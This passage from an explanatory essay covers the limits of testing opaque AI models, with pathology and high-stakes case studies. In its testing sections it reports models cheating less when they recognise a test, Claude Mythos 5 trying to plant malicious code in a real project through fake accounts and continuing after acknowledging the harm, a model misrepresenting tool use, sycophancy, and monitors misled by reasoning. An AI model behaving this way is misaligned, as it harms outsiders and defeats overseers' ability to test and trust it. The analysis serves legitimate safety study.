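Lin and colleagues also measured the harm to downstream tasks. They trained a classifier on representations from UNI, a well-known pathology model, to distinguish two types of soft-tissue cancer. In their most extreme test, each hospital supplied only one of the two diagnoses for training and only the other for testing. Accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 94.0% when the training and test samples were mixed normally. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the classifier had mostly learned to recognise hospitals.

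A more realistic test used samples from new hospitals without reversing anything. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 87.5% on the soft-tissue cancers, and from 94.8% to 93.3% on two types of lung cancer. Lin and colleagues describe the decline in such conditions as slight, but it was larger when they used UNI to predict whether a lung tumour had a mutation in the gene TP53. Accuracy on that task fell from 68.8% to 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

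CONCH, a pathology model trained to match images with text, was much less affected. In the reversed test on lung cancer, its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.2%, while UNI's fell from 94.3% to 79.6%. Lin and colleagues think the text guided CONCH towards features that matter for diagnosis. CLIP also learned by matching images with text but became sensitive to logos, so the benefit probably depends on what the captions describe. CONCH and UNI learned from different data, so the text may not explain the whole difference between them.

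### Attempts to repair pathology models

The traditional remedy, stain normalisation, adjusts the colours of slides from different laboratories so that they look alike, but it helps only partly. After Lin and colleagues applied it to breast-cancer samples from 13 hospitals, a classifier could still identify the hospital from UNI's representations 50.0% of the time, down from 67.5%. On the reversed test for kidney cancer, normalisation improved the results of two pathology models but reduced UNI's accuracy from 72.2% to 58.9%.

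Fine-tuning UNI with diagnostic labels worked better. On the reversed test with lung patches, it raised accuracy from 44.6% to 65.5%, still below the 74.1% achieved on a normal mixture without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning requires labels, and every downstream developer would have to repeat it.

Several groups have therefore tried to repair the pretrained models themselves. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten of them without diagnostic labels and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node images, which had clustered by hospital and not by the presence of cancer, clustered by cancer and hardly at all by hospital after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data included none of the five hospitals in the test. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6, so fine-tuning did not seem to remove useful biological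 information.

These results are promising, but not every model improved equally. On the same lymph-node data, the original Phikon's index rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Filiot and colleagues work at Waiv, which released two of the repaired models. They acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic task will transfer to a new hospital. *HERO* (2026) identifies a related gap in the available tests, which mostly use small patches even though a diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide.

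A lighter approach is to add a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

Collecting slides from more hospitals may not solve the problem. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, includes samples from more than 140 institutions. But according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each of its site codes stands for one combination of institution and cancer type. A model that recognises the site can therefore identify the cancer without learning anything about the disease.

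### When many users share one model

If many developers start from the same pretrained model, its flaws can affect all of their products at once. BIFOLD calls such models "a single point of failure". Suppose 20 hospitals each use a different pretrained model, and each model independently has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. On average, one hospital will have a flawed system, and the chance of ten or more flawed systems is about one in 90 million. If all 20 hospitals use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that every hospital has the flaw.

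Shared flaws also make second opinions less useful. If two systems each miss a fraction p of tumours, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss the same tumour is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two systems each miss 10% of tumours, both will miss 1% of tumours if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A hospital that bought its two systems from different companies might assume their errors were independent, not knowing that both systems used the same pretrained model.

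A shared flaw does not always produce the same errors. Two developers could build classifiers on the same model, which encodes the hospital each slide came from. If a hospital supplied mostly cancers in one developer's training data and mostly healthy tissue in the other's, the two classifiers would tend to err in opposite directions on that hospital's slides. A third developer with balanced data might have no problem. The value of ρ for systems in real use therefore depends on their downstream training data as well as on the base model, and the studies of pathology models discussed here did not measure it.

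One repair to a shared base model can help many users, so Kauffmann and colleagues recommend fixing flaws there instead of in each downstream task. But retraining a large model is expensive, and known flaws can remain until the next release. A repaired model produces different representations, so developers who trained a classifier on the old ones would have to retrain and retest it.

### When pretrained models are more robust

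Some evidence favours pretrained models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared 12 pathology foundation models with older convolutional networks under 11 realistic changes to the images. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalised better to data unlike their training set. The benefit of size levelled off, and mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

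One plausible explanation is that these models have seen more variety. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of mouth-cancer images from several centres, argues that pretraining on slides from many laboratories should make a model less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners than pretraining on everyday photographs. It also cites an independent benchmark in which performance still varied noticeably between sites.

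These findings are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yajnik and colleagues compared complete models, which differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in the use of labels, so their results are more useful to a hospital choosing between existing models. Lin and colleagues changed only the training method, which better isolates the effect of self-supervision. A pretrained model can handle blurred or discoloured slides better than an older network and still make it easy for a downstream classifier to identify which hospital a slide came from.

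The risk is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the downstream training data. Lin and colleagues expect this mainly with rare diseases, for which perhaps no single hospital has samples of every type. Pretrained models are also most attractive for rare diseases, because there are too few labelled samples to train a network from scratch.

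## Why testing before release misses failures

A hospital can test a pretrained model on old cases with known diagnoses before doctors rely on it, even if no one there can find out what the model has learned. Good results are evidence mainly that the model avoids common failures on cases like those tested. Engineers can sometimes work out how a program will handle untested inputs by reading its rules, but with an opaque model they have little evidence beyond the test results.

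### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on any one use with probability p, and failures are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%.

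If a model passes 30,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, that limit still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but even at one in a million the model would fail about ten times a day, and a test of 30,000 cases would have a 97% chance of finding no failures. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and someone has to know the right answer to each.

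The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If 30,000 prompts consist of 300 questions in 100 wordings each, and the wording never affects whether the model fails, the developer has effectively run 300 tests and the bound is 1%.

Aircraft engineers ran into this limit decades ago. A common requirement for critical flight systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 34 years on 10,000 machines running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such rates. Running several separately written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which also takes too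 much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose someone starts with almost no idea of a system's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their calculation, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. Anyone who claims much higher reliability needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. That evidence is hard to get for a neural network, because nobody designed the rules it follows.

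### Cases unlike the test cases

A bound from testing applies only if the cases in use come from the same mixture as the test cases. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice on 0.01% of questions in a single language and on 2% of questions that mix two languages. If 0.1% of the test questions mix languages, the overall failure rate in testing is

0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 2% = 0.012%

If the hospital serves a bilingual district where 10% of questions mix languages, the failure rate in use is 0.21%, about 17 times the rate in testing, even though the chatbot does as well on each kind of question as it did in testing.

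Testers who suspect that language matters can add more mixed questions and measure the two rates separately. But they have to know which differences affect the model's answers, and few would have thought to vary the printed text on X-rays. Releasing a model can also change the mixture, since people give harder tasks to a model they believe is better.

### Outcomes that come late or not at all

A lender that wants to predict whether borrowers will default within three years can test a model only on loans at least three years old, so the test covers borrowers from an earlier economy. Once the model is in use, the lender must wait another three years for full results. If it approves 1,000 loans a month, it will have approved 36,000 before it knows how the first month's loans turned out. Missed payments in the first few months are an earlier signal, but a model can predict those well and still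 be poor at predicting defaults in the third year.

Some decisions prevent the outcomes that would show whether they were right. Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants and 30 of those approved default. The lender sees a default rate of 5% and may be satisfied, but it doesn't know how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The model could have wrongly rejected 20 people or 300, and the lender's records would be identical.

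Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem and studied it in bail decisions, where nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have fled. Some judges are more lenient than others, so if courts assign cases more or less at random, the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges give some idea of what would have happened to those jailed by stricter ones. This method provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail. A lender can get more direct evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though some of those loans will go bad. A hospital could not reasonably do the same, because it would have to send home patients whom a model rates as dangerously ill.

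### People who check less

Developers often test a model alone, but the harm it does in use depends on how many of its errors people catch. Suppose a model misreads 1% of scans. If doctors catch 90% of its errors during a trial, one scan in 1,000 ends in a wrong diagnosis. If they have come to trust the model a year later and catch only half, five in 1,000 do. Good test results can themselves lead doctors to check less.

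Trust in an AI system can have a large effect on its users' accuracy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment did not follow the radiologists over time, so it shows that they deferred to a machine, but not that they gradually became less vigilant.

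### Models that recognise a test

Language models pose a testing problem that aircraft software did not, because they can often distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as one or the other. The model labeled nearly all examples from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

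Suppose a model misbehaves on a share q of tasks, but never when it recognises a test, which it does in a share r of tests. The failure rate that testers observe is

observed rate = (1 − r) × q

If q is 10% and r is 90%, testers will observe a rate of 1%. Running more tests will make their estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment suggesting that some models cheat less when told they are being tested. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and compared the models on a single task, and peralice calls the results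 tentative.

Recognizing a test does not always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, while giving it a wrong purpose made them worse. This may also explain the effect on Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned what the benchmark measured.

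### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well several models could carry out cyberattacks with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

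In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in a simulation without internet access. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. A test that asked the model questions about right and wrong would therefore have given a misleading picture of how it behaves during a long task.

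Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

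Their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for a different reason. It attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included the statement that its tools were returning fabricated results. It might act differently if its reasoning treated the targets as real. Even so, the attacks violated its instructions, and in July Mythos 5 had wrongly described its real target as simulated. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

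### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Testers can learn something about failures they have not yet seen by estimating how likely a model is to produce them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a particular bad behaviour. For a specific text, testers can calculate this probability without waiting for the model to write the text, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. If a text has five tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, for instance, the probability of the whole text is one in ten billion.

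Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of a dangerous answer to any query in a sample rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose that probability is 10⁻¹² for 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ for 10,000, so that a hundredfold increase in queries halves the exponent. Testers who sampled one answer to each of the 10,000 queries would almost certainly see no dangerous answer. If the pattern continues, though, the worst of a million queries will produce a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻³, and a user who repeats that query a few thousand times will probably get one.

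Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. From a sample of 30,000, that would reach 30 million queries, or three days of use in the earlier example. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to calculate the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk:

P(at least one) = 1 − Fⁿ

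where F is the share of queries below that level. If one query in 10,000 is above it, the chance of meeting at least one in 10,000 queries is 63%. Both methods require testers to name the bad behaviour in advance, and both assume that future queries will resemble the sample. A backdoor would break the pattern, because ordinary queries may give no sign of its trigger.

OpenAI tries to make the test sample more realistic by taking recent conversations with an older model, removing the last reply, and having the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as for real traffic. OpenAI reports that its predictions of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. It acknowledges that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages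 a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 50 times daily.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a more detailed account by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports some weaker results. The team settled its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. On the statistical measure the team had chosen in advance, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The method was more useful when the frequency of a misbehaviour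 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across several GPT-5 releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test prompts.

### Release in stages

A developer can also let a small share of users try a model first. If 1% of ten million daily uses go to the new model, it handles 100,000 real cases a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses will appear about ten times on the first day. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs once in a million uses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million uses, or 30 days. If monitoring catches only 30% of failures, the developer needs 100 days for the same chance of noticing one.

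Staged release limits the harm from problems that nobody thought to test for, such as the excessive flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. It does little about loan defaults that take three years to appear, and monitoring can miss problems that are already in the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems because a misconfigured test was connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, so the company did not discover the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

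Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these earlier incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified.

### What knowledge of the inside could add

Understanding a model's mechanism could support conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried. The formula that Nanda and colleagues found in their small addition network predicts its scores for every pair of numbers, including pairs that a tester might never have sampled. For large models, nobody has anything so complete, but even a partial look inside can be worth more than many tests when a failure is rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that causes one failure in a million uses. After 30,000 clean tests, the chance is

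0.1 × 0.97 / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9) = 0.097

or 9.7%. A clean result from the imagined audit described earlier, which catches only 30% of flaws, would reduce it to about 7%, although the catch rate of real audits is unknown.

Testers can also examine a model's internals to find out whether it distinguishes tests from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, and the probes could separate test prompts from real ones. They also classified existing safety tests as tests. Developers could use such probes to find the least realistic tests, even if the model writes nothing about being tested. To check whether the model acts on the difference, researchers would have to weaken the signal in the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

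Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access to the activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they need this access because evaluations based only on outputs are less reliable when models recognise tests. Even full access, however, might show a lender why a model rejected 400 applicants but still not show how many of them would have repaid.

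## Cases in which failures came to light only in real use

Five failures give some idea of how much it would have helped to see inside the systems involved. Two concern chatbots built on self-supervised models, two concern scoring tools in American hospitals that were not self-supervised networks, and one concerns a robotaxi that combined deep learning with a map and prescribed responses to collisions.

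### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company acknowledged risks to mental health but did not identify anyone the update had harmed.

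The fault came from the training that follows pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

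For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change makes user ratings a quarter of the total, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.60. If a second change of the same size raises their share to half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, although either change alone would have left the honest answer ahead.

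The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests of behaviour and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

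A set of prompts in which users describe bad plans and ask for an opinion would probably have caught this failure without anyone looking inside GPT-4o. Comparing the model's neurons before and after the update, as Shone and Dunlap did with other fine-tuned models, might also have worked, but OpenAI does not report trying it. Opacity still contributed to the failure, since engineers could not work out from the reward signals what the combined training would produce. They relied on tests instead, and then gave the favourable results more weight than their own experts' doubts.

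### Lawsuits over chatbot harms

Lawsuits since 2025 make much graver claims about chatbots, though a complaint contains only one side's allegations. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven private suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whose claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. In 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June that year, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and hiding serious risks from the public.

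Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the main allegations. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to harm others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

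According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

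According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answers that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. The company also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures on typical use don't rule out the exceptional cases that the suits are about. If 99% of teenage users spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent five hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

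How much opacity mattered here depends on facts still in dispute. If Florida is right that OpenAI ignored internal warnings, the company already knew enough to act, and understanding the network better would have helped little. If OpenAI did not know, the question is whether it could have found out by testing long conversations with distressed users. Its account of the GPT-4o update offers some support for this second possibility. The company wrote that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people had begun to use ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

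A saved conversation can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but proving that those words caused what the person did afterwards also requires evidence about the person's life, which even a complete explanation of the network would not provide. It is also hard to say how long any failure went unnoticed. OpenAI had replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times in the three and a half years between its release and Florida's lawsuit.

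### A sepsis alarm that outsiders could not read

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. It was a logistic regression, far simpler than a deep network. It had the same form as the probes described earlier, but its inputs were facts about the patient instead of activations. Anyone with the inputs and weights could see what raised a patient's score, but the model was proprietary, so outsiders had to judge it mainly by its results.

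In 2021, three years after the release of Epic's sepsis model, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. It caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, so it missed 67%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and those are the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

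The study did not establish that missed alerts caused any deaths, since doctors often recognised sepsis without the model. The model's performance also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several likely reasons for the poor results, including the original model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could get credit for a warning that came after the doctor's own suspicion. Outsiders who could read the formula might have noticed this at once. But they could not have learned from the formula how well the model worked at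 a particular hospital, because that depends on the patients and how staff treat them.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees. It is harder to interpret than a logistic regression, but more accurate. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

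Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the new version raised an alert for about 17% of the others, so the share of correct alerts was

0.60 × 0.041 / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.13

or 13%. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A hospital that copied its setting from another could therefore miss many patients or swamp its nurses with alerts. All four systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients, so the results may be too favourable for a hospital that skips this step. And at Michigan, the analysis left out 30% of sepsis cases because those patients developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

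By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

The other hospital tool predicted its target reasonably well, but the target was badly chosen. American health systems used the tool to find patients with complex needs who could be offered extra help, and it affected millions of people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

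Even a perfect forecast of costs would have had this flaw. Suppose patients with good access to care cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness, and patients with poor access cost $1,400. If a programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $7,000, patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, while those in the second need five.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The disparity therefore harmed Black patients who needed the help and did not get it, although the estimate does not measure how much their health suffered. The patient records went back to 2013, so the problem had existed for years before the study appeared in October 2019.

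The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with signs of illness that the tool was not trained to predict, such as uncontrolled disease. A faithful explanation of an individual score would not have exposed the flaw. It might have correctly attributed a low score to the patient's low past costs. Searching the formula for race would also have found nothing, because the tool did not use race as an input. Without needing a more transparent model, the researchers then worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

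### A robotaxi that moved again after a crash

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She was severely injured. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's report with California regulators.

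| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends its first command to brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
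| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent could explain the second movement in some detail. The software located a collision from the positions of objects it had tracked just before impact. By then the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only after it detected that its wheels were turning at different rates.

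The deep-learning model that predicted where people and vehicles would go was the part of the system most like a black box. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises the car's reliance on it. While the woman crossed its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The planning software also checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. That gap was in the planner's design and did not depend on the opacity of the network's weights.

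Koopman and Exponent judge the first impact differently. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman stresses that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, and Exponent's own calculation supports this. There is little to dispute about the second movement, because Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating.

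The software's tracking of the woman became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, and the reason remains partly unclear because much of the analysis is redacted. But Exponent found that her intermittent classification did not affect the decision to pull over, since the software treats any object that is not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Testing how the car behaved with a person underneath it would probably have been more useful than decoding the prediction model. A rule requiring the car to wait for remote staff would probably have been more useful too. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving again by then.

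Those staff saw part of what happened almost immediately, and more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency that day left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

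### Opacity as a cause and as a cover

Opacity is part of the cause of a failure when developers cannot foresee a behaviour because they do not understand the system they have trained. When the cause lies elsewhere, opacity only helps to hide the failure, which people take longer to find because they cannot see how the system works. Of the five cases, the GPT-4o update is the only one with good evidence that opacity was part of the cause, and even there an ordinary test would probably have caught the problem.

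Five cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is, and they are a biased sample. People noticed these failures because they could see the flattery, count the missed sepsis cases or watch a video of the crash. A flaw that could be found only by inspecting the network would be much less likely to become well known.

| Case | Direct cause | Was opacity part of the cause? | Did it help to hide the failure? |
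|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Combined reward signals favoured agreeable answers | Yes, because nobody could predict their joint effect | Yes, but a test for flattery would probably have exposed it |
| Chatbot lawsuits | Not established | Unknown | Unknown; Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed warnings it already had |
| Epic sepsis model | Probably a poor choice of predictors and training labels, and a poor fit to some hospitals | No, the formula was simple | Yes, through commercial secrecy |
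| Health-risk score | Cost stood in for medical need | No | Very little; a comparison with patients' health exposed it |
| Cruise dragging | A wrong estimate of the woman's position, a map error and a prescribed pullover | At most a small part, through unexplained tracking errors | Not from Cruise's engineers; the company's omissions kept it from regulators |

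## Whether a model must be understood before it is used for high-impact decisions

Hospitals and lenders usually have to decide whether to use a model before anyone fully understands it. Some researchers would rule out an opaque model wherever a readable one works as well. Others would accept any model that has proved reliable, much as doctors accept drugs whose mechanism they don't know. The disagreement depends partly on two factual questions, how much less accurate readable models are and whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

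### Using readable models instead

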